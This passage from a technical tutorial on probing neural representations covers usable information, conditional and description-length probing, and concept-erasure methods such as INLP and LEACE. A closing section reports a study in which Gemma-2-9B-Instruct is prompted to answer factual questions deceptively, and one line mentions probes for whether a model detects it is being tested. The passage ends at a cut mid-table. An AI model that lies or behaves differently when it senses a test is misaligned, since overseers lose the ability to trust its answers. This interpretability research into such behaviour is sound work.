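The misfit is the KL divergence between the probe's probabilities and the true probabilities of each label given the representation. $H(T)$ and $I(T;R)$ are the same for every decoder of the same vectors, so the decoders in a profile differ only in their misfit.

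In practice you only know the loss of the decoders you managed to train. Apart from sampling error, each decoder's held-out loss gives a lower bound on the usable information for its class. If a wide network does worse than a linear probe it could have imitated, its training failed, and its worse result is not evidence about the representation.

Overconfidence can also hide information. Suppose a probe is right 97% of the time but gives the true label a probability of one in a billion whenever it is wrong. Its loss is about 0.9 bits, almost as bad as a blind guess. If it gave every answer 97% confidence, the loss would be 0.19 bits. Shrinking a linear probe's weights makes it less confident without changing its answers, so their overall scale is worth tuning on separate data.

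Xu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error of an estimate made from $N$ examples. It has a term for how well the class can fit random noise, plus

$$2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $B$ is the largest log loss a decoder can have on one example and the bound holds with probability $1 - 2\delta$. With 10,000 examples, a maximum loss of 5 bits and 95% confidence, this term alone is 0.27 bits. That is far too loose to confirm a finding of 0.05 bits. A held-out set does much better for a particular decoder: if its losses have a standard deviation of 0.5 bits, 10,000 held-out examples fix their average to within about 0.01.

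### What each decoder assumes

Each decoder in a profile does well only if the network stores the property in a form the decoder can use. The table lists the form each decoder assumes and the usable bits it would extract from layer A of the three-bit network. Layer A holds the inputs $(a, b, c)$ unchanged, and the network's output is $a$ XOR $b$.

| Decoder | Assumption about the encoding | $a$ XOR $b$ | $a$ | $c$ |
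|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | None; it sets the starting loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference of means | The property shifts the average vector, and other variation doesn't hide the shift | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Logistic regression | The label becomes steadily more likely along some direction | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Quadratic polynomial | The label depends on products of two coordinates, as distances do | 1 | 1 | 1 |
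| Nearest neighbours | Inputs with the same label have nearby vectors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Network with one hidden unit | One direction is enough, with one bend in the response | 0.31 | 1 | 1 |
| Network with two hidden units | A response with two bends is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The network's own later layers | The network can read the property and carry it to its output | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For layer B, which holds only $(a, c)$, every decoder finds 0 bits about $a$ XOR $b$.

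The network with one hidden unit gets 0.31 bits because it can single out one of the four combinations of $a$ and $b$, such as both being −1. It must make the same prediction for the other three, two of which have the opposite answer to the third. Its loss is zero on the first combination and 0.92 bits on the other three, for an average of 0.69 bits. A second unit is enough to compute $|a+b|$, which gives the answer exactly.

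The difference-of-means decoder draws a line between the average vectors of the two classes and measures how far along it each input lies. It can fail where another linear probe succeeds. Suppose one coordinate holds the label, +1 or −1, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10, and a second coordinate holds the same noise alone. The averages differ only in the first coordinate, so the decoder uses only that one and is right 54% of the time. A trained linear probe can subtract the second coordinate from the first and always be right.

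Results for the trained linear probe should include the loss at every penalty tried, since a strong penalty can hide a property that the network stores at a small scale. A neural network probe should be widened until its held-out loss stops falling. The width at which the loss levels off gives a rough idea of how much computation the probe has to do. A nearest-neighbour decoder needs no assumption about the shape of the boundary between labels, but irrelevant variation can easily dominate the distances. Its probability for each label is that label's share of the nearest 50 or so examples.

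You can use the network's own later layers as a decoder by running the network forward from the chosen state and trying to predict the property from the output. You can also train a linear readout on the final state, with the layers in between frozen. In a transformer, the later layers also take input from other tokens, so the information behind a correct prediction may not come from the state you are studying.

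In a real network, accuracy can be almost the same across decoder classes. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* reports probes for whether a word is singular or plural in the smallest Pythia model, whose states have 512 coordinates. A linear probe reached a balanced accuracy of 91.9% after 38 seconds of training, and a full quadratic probe reached 91.7% after 44 minutes. The quadratic probe's roughly 131,000 extra weights did not improve accuracy, so there is little reason to think the model stores grammatical number as a product of coordinates.

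### Why processing can make information usable

Xu and colleagues use encryption to explain the difference between usable and Shannon information. Suppose you intercept an encrypted message and want to know whether it orders an attack. With the basic form of RSA, a common encryption scheme, anyone with the public key could in principle encrypt every possible message and see which one matches. The encrypted text therefore determines the original, and both carry the same Shannon information about the attack. But an ordinary text classifier would get almost nothing from the encrypted version, so decrypting the message raises the usable information for that classifier from about zero to perhaps one bit.

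Neural networks can also make information more usable. In the three-bit network that computes $ab$, a later layer raises the information usable by a linear probe from 0 bits to 1, while the Shannon information stays at 1. Processing can lower usable information too, as encrypting the message would. It therefore makes sense to compare a network's layers in usable bits even when the input can be recovered exactly from every layer.

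Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, use this to answer the argument by Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues that BERT's vectors contain exactly the same information as the sentence. An arbitrary number unique to each sentence would have the same mutual information with any property as BERT's vectors do, but would be much less useful. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues doubted that looking for syntax in such vectors was meaningful, whereas Hewitt and colleagues conclude that mutual information is the wrong thing to measure.

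Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) apply the distinction to training in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. A maths question already determines its answer, so training can't add Shannon information about the answer to a complete representation of the question, but it can make the answer easier to compute. They found two checkpoints of OLMo, an open language model, that both solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. After the same further training with rewards for correct answers, the best run from one checkpoint solved 8.5% and the best from the other solved 55%. This training changes the network, so the method measures what a model can learn to do rather than what a frozen representation contains.

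### Count only what the representation adds

Researchers often subtract a baseline's score from the representation's score. The difference can be negative even when the representation is useful. Suppose a representation records a word's part of speech only when the word is ambiguous, as "run" is. Most words aren't ambiguous, so a probe that sees only the word would score higher than one that sees only the representation.

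Hewitt and colleagues instead give the baseline to both probes. One probe receives the baseline joined to the representation, and the other receives the baseline joined to a string of zeros. The difference between their losses estimates the conditional usable information, where $S$ is the baseline:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T \mid S) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid S) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid S, R)$$

They tested both methods on ELMo with linear probes, using its context-free word vectors as the baseline. The table gives their results in bits for the two layers that add context.

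| Property | Subtraction, layer 1 | Subtraction, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, detailed tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Hewitt and Liang had suspected that the first layer looked better for parts of speech because words are easier to identify from it. The conditional results support this explanation, since the gap between the layers shrinks from 0.04 bits to 0.02 or 0.01 when both probes are given the word. In RoBERTa, a transformer with twelve layers, part-of-speech information appears to fade in the later layers when measured by subtraction. The conditional measure shows that only the information already available from the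 word vectors fades, while the information added by context remains until much deeper layers.

The sentiment row shows roughly how much error these numbers contain. A linear probe that receives both inputs can ignore the baseline, so the true conditional figure can't be lower than the one from subtraction. The measured figure for the first layer is lower, at 0.17 bits against 0.18, which must be due to imperfect training or a limited sample. A difference of 0.01 bits between layers therefore means little.

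Conditional information still depends on the decoder class. Suppose the baseline is $a$, the representation is $b$ and the target is $a$ XOR $b$. A quadratic probe gains 0 bits from $b$ alone, but 1 bit from $b$ if it already has $a$. Logistic regression gains 0 bits in both cases. A large conditional score can therefore mean that the representation is informative only in combination with the baseline.

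The baseline can be any information the probe should get no credit for using. For example, if word counts separate the labels in a dataset, as they do for some prompts meant to show whether a model detects that it is being tested, you can give the word counts to both probes.

### Count the cost of learning the rule

Usable information depends only on the best decoder in a class, however many examples it takes to find it. Minimum description length probing also counts that effort. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice and Bob both have the vectors but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send them to him in as few bits as possible. Their online code works like this:

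1. Alice and Bob agree on a type of probe, its random seed, its training procedure and a division of the data into blocks.
2. Alice sends the first block of labels without a model. With $K$ possible labels, each costs $\log_2 K$ bits.
3. Both train the same probe on that block. Alice uses its predictions to send the next block, and each label costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the probe gave it.
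4. Both retrain the probe on everything sent so far, and repeat until Bob has all the labels.

Alice never sends the probe, since Bob can train an identical one. But if a rule takes many examples to learn, she needs more bits to send the early blocks. Suppose there are 8,000 balanced yes-or-no labels, and Alice and Bob train probes after 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 of them. The first block takes 1,000 bits. If the probes then have losses of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 bits per label, the remaining blocks take 200 bits each and the total is 1,600. If the losses are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, the total is 4,900. The probes in these two cases might still be equally accurate after training on all 8,000 labels.

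Voita and Titov also used a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights along with the labels. A weight takes more bits to send the further it moves from a distribution agreed in advance and the more precisely she has to specify it. They used a probe with two hidden layers on ELMo and applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's control task, which gives each word a random tag. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for real parts of speech and the second is for random tags.

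| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| First contextual layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| Second contextual layer | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

In the first contextual layer, the accuracies differ by less than six points, but the code for the random tags is more than five times as long. On the word vectors, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, yet the code for the random tags is still longer. The variational code also removes hidden units that take more bits to describe than they save. Starting from two layers of 1,000 units, it kept 55 and 35 units for the real tags in the first contextual layer, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

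Voita and Titov found description length more stable than accuracy. The random seed changed which of the two contextual layers was more accurate on real tags, but their ranking by code length stayed the same. With ten probe settings on the word vectors, the real tags always had the shorter code, while accuracy gave what they call the wrong result in eight. Description length also separated trained and untrained networks better. On a different part-of-speech dataset, a probe scored 97.8% on the first contextual layer of the trained ELMo and 95.7% on a version with random weights above the word vectors, but the untrained version needed an online code about 50% longer.

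Part of the gap in code length between real and random tags does not come from the representation. If 40,000 words each have a random 4-bit tag, any code needs at least 160 kilobits on average to specify the tags. Comparing code lengths for the same labels across layers or networks is therefore more informative than comparing real labels with random ones.

Code length also depends on which rules the code can describe briefly. In the earlier example, a layer holds 20 bits unchanged and the target is the exclusive or of two of them. If the probe receives all 190 products of two bits, Alice can name the right one in less than 8 bits. If it receives only the 20 bits, it has to compute the product using several weights, which makes the code longer. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, object to description length because a researcher can favour whichever probes they like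 by changing the prior distribution over weights. Hewitt and colleagues make the related point that penalising complexity doesn't remove the need to choose a class of probes.

### Plot accuracy against complexity

Pimentel and colleagues suggest plotting every probe by its complexity and accuracy. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and these probes form a frontier. One representation is clearly better than another if its frontier shows higher accuracy at every level of complexity.

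They measured the complexity of linear probes by the rank of the weight matrix, which is the number of independent directions the probe uses, and by the nuclear norm, a smoother measure that also depends on the size of the weights. For each language, representation and task, they trained 50 linear probes with various limits on rank and 50 with various penalties on the norm. They also trained 50 networks with up to five hidden layers of 32 to 1,024 units. To compare the complexity of different kinds of network, they measured how many shuffled labels each could memorise. Unlike Hewitt and Liang, they shuffled labels across individual words in the text and scored the probes on their training data.

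The results show why simplicity alone is a bad guide. If you allow only very simple probes, the best representation for predicting parts of speech is a separate code for each word, regardless of context. Giving each English word its usual tag is 86% accurate, and such a code makes that lookup as easy as possible. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, these codes and fastText's context-free vectors beat BERT at every level of probe complexity, as measured by the nuclear norm. Conditional probing would measure no gain from the word codes if the baseline already identified the word.

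BERT did better when Pimentel and colleagues asked probes to find the grammatical parent of every word in a sentence, a task that depends much more on context. They summarised each frontier by the area under it, which for English was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for the word codes. Marathi was an exception, with 0.25 for BERT and 0.27 for fastText. They advise against reporting the area without the curve, because the area alone doesn't show where the representations differ.

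### Choose nonlinear decoders that survive a change of coordinates

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* proposes a rule for narrowing down the many possible nonlinear decoders. Two language models can produce identical outputs while storing their states in different coordinates. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, the final states of two such models differ only by an invertible affine map, which is a linear map plus a shift. Such a map preserves the information in the states, so a class of probes should be able to give the same scores after it is applied.

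The paper then proves that the only simple classes that meet this requirement are polynomials up to some maximum degree. A class is simple here if every score is a weighted sum of a fixed, finite list of continuous functions. Linear probes have degree 1, and quadratic probes have degree 2.

The rule excludes quadratic probes that may use only a few products of coordinates. The product of coordinates 3 and 7 is a single term in the original coordinates, but after a rotation, expressing it can require products of every pair of coordinates. In a test with 64 coordinates, the researchers applied 20 random affine changes. They could rewrite a full quadratic probe to give the same scores to within about $10^{-11}$, but a probe restricted to the 50 products chosen in the original coordinates had an average $R^2$ of −18.3, far worse than a constant guess.

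They also applied 20 coordinate changes to a reduced version of the smallest Pythia model's states and retrained several kinds of probe after each one. A probe that adds a linear term to the product of two linear scores had a mean AUROC of 0.985, with little variation across the changes. A neural network with a similar number of weights averaged 0.848, with a standard deviation of 0.19.

That result doesn't show that small networks are the wrong class. A network's first layer can absorb any affine change, so the functions it can represent are just as stable as the polynomials. The theorem doesn't cover networks because they don't form a class of weighted sums, since adding two networks of ten units may produce one that needs twenty. The single-product probes that the paper recommends don't form such a class either. The network's poor results must therefore come from how it was trained.

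Whether a decoder's score is stable under a change of coordinates depends on the whole training procedure, including the penalty and the optimiser. Rescaling one coordinate changes the nearest neighbours, the difference-of-means probe and the effect of any penalty on the size of the weights. A practical test is to apply a few random changes of coordinates to the saved vectors, retrain every decoder and see which scores change.

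The argument is also weaker in the middle of a network, as the paper acknowledges, because the proof covers only the final states. Some layers apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, which gives individual coordinates a special role, so a probe that reads only a few coordinates may be sensible there.

### Read the profile

It also helps to run the same profile on a control task and report both accuracy and loss. Zhu and Rudzicz ranked more than 10,000 probe settings by their advantage over a control, once using accuracy with random labels as the control, and once using loss with randomised vectors as the control. They describe the two rankings as agreeing closely, but the correlations were only 0.09 to 0.16. Even when the control was the same, the correlations between rankings by accuracy and by loss were only 0.06 to 0.18.

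No profile shows that the network uses the property. In the three-bit network, the output depends on $a$ but not on $c$, yet the two have the same profile in layer A. Every trained decoder reads both perfectly, and neither can be recovered from the network's output alone.

| Profile | Reading | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| All classes are close to the constant guess | The property is absent, or stored in a form that none of these decoders can read | Collisions, and whether the same decoders find a planted variable |
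| Only flexible classes score high, and they do badly on the control task | The property is present but not linearly accessible; the network may store it nonlinearly, or the probe may compute it from simpler parts | The smallest polynomial or network that works, and whether relabelling the target makes a linear probe succeed |
| All classes score high | The property, or something that goes with it in this dataset, is easy to read | Conditional information beyond the text, and held-out families of examples |
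| Flexible classes score high on the control task too | The probe can memorise the labels, so its score is weak evidence about the representation | Narrower probes, description length, and test items that the probe can't look up |

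## Remove the property and see whether the output changes

A probe can pass all the checks described so far and still detect a property that the network doesn't use. One way to show this is to train a network on data where a property never varies, so it can't help with the answer, and then probe for that property.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (*Probing the Probing Paradigm*, 2020) did this with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From a standard collection of 392,702 sentence pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. A network trained on these pairs gains nothing by telling past from present. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on an equal number of ordinary pairs. They repeated the experiment with pairs in which every subject was singular, and again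 with pairs in which every object was singular. The table gives the probe's accuracy on a recurrent network that reads each sentence in both directions and averages its states. Guessing scores 50%.

| Property | Network trained on ordinary pairs (%) | Network trained on pairs where the property never varies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
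| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Most of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors and trained on the full collection, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even with random vectors, ordinary and restricted training gave almost the same accuracy (63.8% and 63.1%). However, some present-tense sentences probably remained in the restricted training data, because the researchers' rules for labelling tense agreed with the probing benchmark's labels only 89% of the time.

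Their synthetic test doesn't have this problem. A network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" at a random later position in half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could tell well above chance whether a string contained one. The probe did worse on networks with fewer hidden units, so spare capacity may be partly why networks keep irrelevant information.

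A model can also give poor answers even when its activations contain information that would improve them. In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) gave eight language models technical drawings as text that listed each line or circle with its coordinates. The models had to name the relation between two of these shapes from eight options, such as parallel or tangent. The researchers scored answers by macro-F1. The F1 score for each relation combines the share of its cases found with the share of guesses of that relation that are right. Macro-F1 is the average of these eight scores, and chance is 0.125.

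| Decoder | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Linear probe of the trained models | 0.68–0.73 |
| Linear probe of the same architectures with random weights | 0.48–0.55 |
| Linear classifier on the raw coordinates | 0.37 |
| Decision trees on the raw coordinates | 0.70 |
| The models' own answers | 0.03–0.34 |

The probes also scored 0.56 to 0.60 higher than probes trained on shuffled labels. The decision trees show that the coordinates alone largely determine the relation, so pretraining mainly made the relation easier for a linear probe to decode. The models' answers were poor partly because of the answer format. Mistral-7B, for example, answered "coincident" 99.8% of the time. Correcting for each model's preference for certain labels raised the models' scores only to 0.14–0.38. Fine-tuning three of the models on 400 labelled pairs raised their scores from 0.09–0.14 to 0.64–0.70, but fine-tuning can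 teach a model new features as well as how to use existing ones in its answers.

Liang and colleagues also tried to change the models' answers by adding the difference between two relations' average activations. At the greatest strength, this changed at most 7% of answers to the intended relation, not consistently more than adding random directions did. This is weak evidence that the models don't use the information, because adding the same direction every time may not work if the models store the relation differently for different drawings. Removing the information tests this more directly.

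### Project the property out

The best-known method for erasing a property is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works like this:

1. Train a linear probe for the property on saved activations. Call its weight vector $w$.
2. Remove the part of each activation vector $h$ that lies along $w$:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

3. Train a new probe on the cleaned vectors and remove its direction too. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.
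4. Run the network on test inputs, apply the same projections at the chosen layer, let the remaining layers finish, and compare the outputs with the originals.

After the second step, $w \cdot h' = 0$ for every input, so the first probe makes the same prediction for all of them. A probe for a property with $k$ labels has $k$ weight vectors, so each round can remove up to $k$ directions.

In the three-bit network, layer A holds $(a, b, c)$. Erasing $c$ leaves $(a, b, 0)$ and doesn't change the output, which correctly shows that the network doesn't use $c$. Erasing $a$ leaves $(0, b, c)$, so the product the network computes is 0 for every input. This is halfway between "yes" and "no", so the answer is lost.

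But if you try to erase $a$ XOR $b$ from layer A, a logistic probe for it is at chance from the start, so the procedure stops without removing anything and the output can't change. It would be wrong to conclude that the network doesn't use $a$ XOR $b$, because that is what the network outputs. Erasure therefore needs a probe that can decode the property.

Removing part of a vector can damage the output, whatever that part contains. The standard control is to remove the same number of random directions. If this damages the output as much as removing the property's directions does, the damage is not evidence that the network uses the property.

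### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to remove six grammatical properties and similar labels from BERT's final layer. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word at each position. BERT could see the word it was predicting in this experiment, so its accuracy before the removal was about 94%.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after removing random directions (%) |
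|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The test gives a clear positive result for coarse parts of speech. Removing them lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by only 4. Removing phrase boundaries made BERT's predictions very slightly better, even though a probe found them far more often than the roughly 59% expected from guessing.

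The result for grammatical relations is much harder to interpret. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves little information of any kind, and removing random directions was almost as harmful. In a second experiment, BERT had to predict hidden words, and INLP's count of removed directions for this property reached 820, more than the number of dimensions in the vector. Word accuracy fell to 4.67% whether the removed directions were learned or random. Without the random control, this drop would have looked like the strongest effect in the study.

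Elazar and colleagues also checked whether they had removed more than the property itself. They gave the true label back to the network as an extra input and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered from 61.9% to 97.3% for coarse parts of speech, but only from 7.1% to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the latter removal had destroyed other useful information too. (Retraining raises accuracy by three or four points even when nothing has been removed.)

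Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal (p = 0.87). With only six properties, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. INLP also removed a different number of directions for each property. The result for phrase boundaries is better evidence that a probe can score well on information the rest of the network doesn't need.

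An average over all words can hide which words a property matters for. When BERT had to predict hidden words, removing information about coarse parts of speech lowered its accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences, its prediction changed from "and" to "rotate" or from "of" to "say". Across 12,700 positions that called for a determiner, a conjunction or punctuation, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times afterwards. One would expect these errors from a model without part-of-speech information, so they are more convincing evidence than a fall in accuracy alone.

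### Erase with less damage

INLP removes many directions because each probe finds only part of the information about the property. *LEACE* (2023) reports a repeat of the experiment on parts of speech, in which 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions from BERT's vectors and a probe still did better than guessing. The paper's new method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), removed 17 dimensions.

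LEACE relies on a theorem that a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average vector. Equal averages are enough because, for log loss and other convex losses, replacing each input's vector with its class average cannot raise a linear probe's expected loss. If the averages are all equal, this replacement gives every input the same vector, so the probe can only make a constant guess.

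So it is enough to make the averages equal, and LEACE does this with the smallest average squared change to the vectors of any affine edit. For a property with two values, let $\delta$ be the difference between the two class averages, $\mu$ the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix. LEACE replaces each vector $x$ with

$$x' = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta$$

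The fraction is a linear readout of the property, scaled so that its values at the two class averages differ by 1. Subtracting that fraction of $\delta$ therefore makes the averages equal.

The choice of removal method can change the layer at which a property seems to matter most. When used to remove part-of-speech information from BERT, LEACE had only mild effects on the model's predictions up to layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11, while INLP's largest effect was at layer 6. INLP removes hundreds of dimensions, so its effect at layer 6 may have little to do with parts of speech.

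LEACE's guarantee covers linear probes judged by a convex loss, but some other linear readouts still work after erasure. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative under AUROC when its average is the same with and without the property. Suppose a coordinate is always 0 when the property is absent. When the property is present, the coordinate is +1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise. Both averages are 0, but ranking inputs by this coordinate gives an AUROC of 90%. In layer A of the three-bit network, the average vector is also the same for both values of $a$ XOR $b$, so LEACE would change nothing.

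### When linear erasure leaves the property behind

The rest of a network is nonlinear, so it may still use information that a linear eraser leaves behind. Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from one layer of BERT and trained new probes on the later layers. When they removed the property from one of the first seven layers, accuracy in the later layers was only 6 to 13 points below normal. This makes sense because the vectors still contained other information about each word, from which later layers could work out its part of speech again. When they removed it from one of the upper layers, accuracy fell by 17 to 46 points.

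One remedy is to erase the property from every layer, which *LEACE* calls concept scrubbing. The method starts with the first layer and fits each eraser to activations that earlier erasers have already changed. The table shows the prediction loss, in bits per byte of text, after scrubbing part-of-speech information from four language models.

| Model | No change | Random directions | LEACE | SAL (an earlier linear eraser) | Guessing by word frequency |
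|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |

Removing random directions did almost no harm, so the models probably do depend on the information that LEACE removed. But the loss for Pythia 6.9B after scrubbing is worse than that of a model that ignores context and predicts tokens only from their overall frequency. A model that had lost only one kind of information should do better than that, so scrubbing must have disrupted this model more generally. The larger losses with SAL, which applies a cruder correction, also suggest that the damage depends heavily on the erasure method.

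Scrubbing still removes only linear information, so a study should also train nonlinear probes on the erased vectors. The LEACE paper expresses doubt that a general method can hide a property from every nonlinear decoder without damaging other information. Erasers built for one family of nonlinear functions have not worked well against others.

### When erasure removes other properties too

A probe uses anything that helps it predict the label, including features of other properties. Suppose the subject and the nearest noun agree in number in 90% of sentences. The number of each has its own coordinate, equal to +1 or −1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best least-squares probe for the subject's number gives the noun's coordinate 59% as much weight as the subject's. Projecting out the probe's direction therefore also removes some information about the noun's number.

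Kumar, Tan and Sharma, in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022), found that their probes gave some weight to other features even in a setup designed to favour learning the target property alone. If the network's output changes after researchers use such a probe to remove the property, the cause may be the loss of one of those other features.

Balancing the training data helps when you can label the other property. In the example, the noun's weight drops to zero if the subject and noun agree in exactly half of the sentences. You can also train separate probes for the other properties and check whether they still work after the erasure. Neither method helps with a correlated property that nobody has labeled.

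### When the network has another copy

Erasure can also miss a property that the network uses if the network stores it more than once. Suppose two coordinates of a vector both equal the property. A probe may read only the first while the network reads only the second. Editing the first coordinate then changes the probe's answer but not the network's output. The output also stays the same if the network can use either copy.

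Tucker and colleagues address this with dropout probes in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022). During training, they hide a random subset of the activations from the probe and change the subset with every batch. A probe that relied on one copy would fail whenever that copy was hidden, so the probe has to learn to use all of them. An edit based on this probe should change every copy, including any that the network uses. But the edit also affects more of the vector, which makes it more likely to disturb other information.

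INLP's repeated rounds and LEACE's equal averages also remove linear copies of the property in the same vector, but not copies at other token positions. If you erase a subject's grammatical number only at the verb's position, the next layer can read it again from the subject's position. A test of whether the network as a whole uses the property has to remove it from every position that later layers can read.

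### Measure what the intervention removed

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) define two scores to address these concerns in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*. Completeness measures how thoroughly an intervention changes the target property, and selectivity measures how little it changes other properties. This selectivity is unrelated to the selectivity of a probe, which compares the probe's accuracy on real labels with its accuracy on random ones. They calculate both scores with validation probes, which they train on different data from the data used to train the intervention's probes.

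If an erasure is complete, a validation probe should give all $k$ values of the property equal probability. With $P$ for the probabilities it actually gives, $U$ for equal probabilities and TV for total variation distance,

$$\text{completeness} = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\mathrm{TV}(P, U)$$

For a property with two values, a validation probe that is still 90% confident after the intervention gives a completeness of 0.2. Selectivity is 1 minus the ratio of the change in the validation probe's probabilities for another property to the largest possible change. An intervention's reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity. Doing nothing is therefore perfectly selective but has a reliability of zero if the property was fully readable, because its completeness is zero.

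Canby and colleagues tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb must agree with "boy". They targeted the subject's grammatical number, and the other property was the number of the noun just before the gap. The table shows results for BERT's final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
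|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removes the property | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes the property | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Gives the property its opposite value, using linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Gives the property its opposite value, using a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP but pushes each vector across the probes' decision boundaries instead of projecting it onto them. This raised completeness from 0.33 to 1.00, with only a small loss of selectivity. BERT's accuracy on the verb was originally 98.6%, and the more complete and reliable interventions tended to lower it more. An incomplete erasure can therefore make a property look less important than it is.

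The low completeness of INLP and RLACE may partly be a measurement problem, as Canby and colleagues acknowledge. Every English subject in their data is either singular or plural, so the validation probes were never trained on vectors without number, and the probes' confidence on such vectors may mean very little. The comparison between AlterRep and FGSM doesn't have this problem, because both methods are meant to change number to a value that real sentences have.

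No method was reliable in every layer. Nonlinear methods such as FGSM did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the smallest Pythia model, and reports perfect completeness for a new method. Completeness and selectivity depend on which validation probes a study includes, so a high score doesn't rule out damage to properties nobody measured.

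### Remove parts of a truth probe

Erasure can also test which of the features a probe uses affect the network's output. Tiwari and colleagues tested the truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct this way, using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to describe each activation as a sum of a few features. They prompted the model to answer factual questions deceptively. As the first section reported, removing 16 features that ranked highly for both the probe and the model's answer flipped 13% of answers, more than removing random features or features that ranked highly only for the probe.

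A larger set of 54 shared features flipped 27%. The effect peaked at 31% with 96 features and then fell to 10% with 126, because the lowest-ranked features pushed the answers the other way. Removing more features is therefore not always a stronger test, so it makes sense to report the effect at several set sizes.

Removing the same number of random features as a control may change the vectors by a different amount. But the size of the change doesn't explain the result here. Removing the shared features flipped about twice as many answers as removing the 16 features most aligned with the probe, even though the shared features accounted for only 5.7% of the activation's length, compared with 13.9% for the probe-aligned features. Every output was still a valid "True" or "False", so the flips weren't caused by nonsense outputs.

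Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18% of answers, so the direction does affect the output. The problem was choosing features only by how closely they align with it. When Tiwari and colleagues also considered how strongly each feature was active, removing the best 16 features flipped 17.6% of answers.

These flips don't show that the model uses its knowledge of the truth to decide how to lie. In a sample of 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from True to False and only 4 from False to True. The researchers see this as evidence that the features support the answer "True", but the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, so many more answers could flip in that direction. The removal flipped 12% of the original "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the removal didn't make the model more truthful.

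The main experiments cover one model, one layer, one sparse autoencoder and one task. Tiwari and colleagues claim only that their features influence the answer in this setting, not that they carry out deception in general.

### What an effect or a null result supports

The table lists the main outcomes of an erasure and what each one supports.

| Result of the erasure | What you can conclude |
|---|---|
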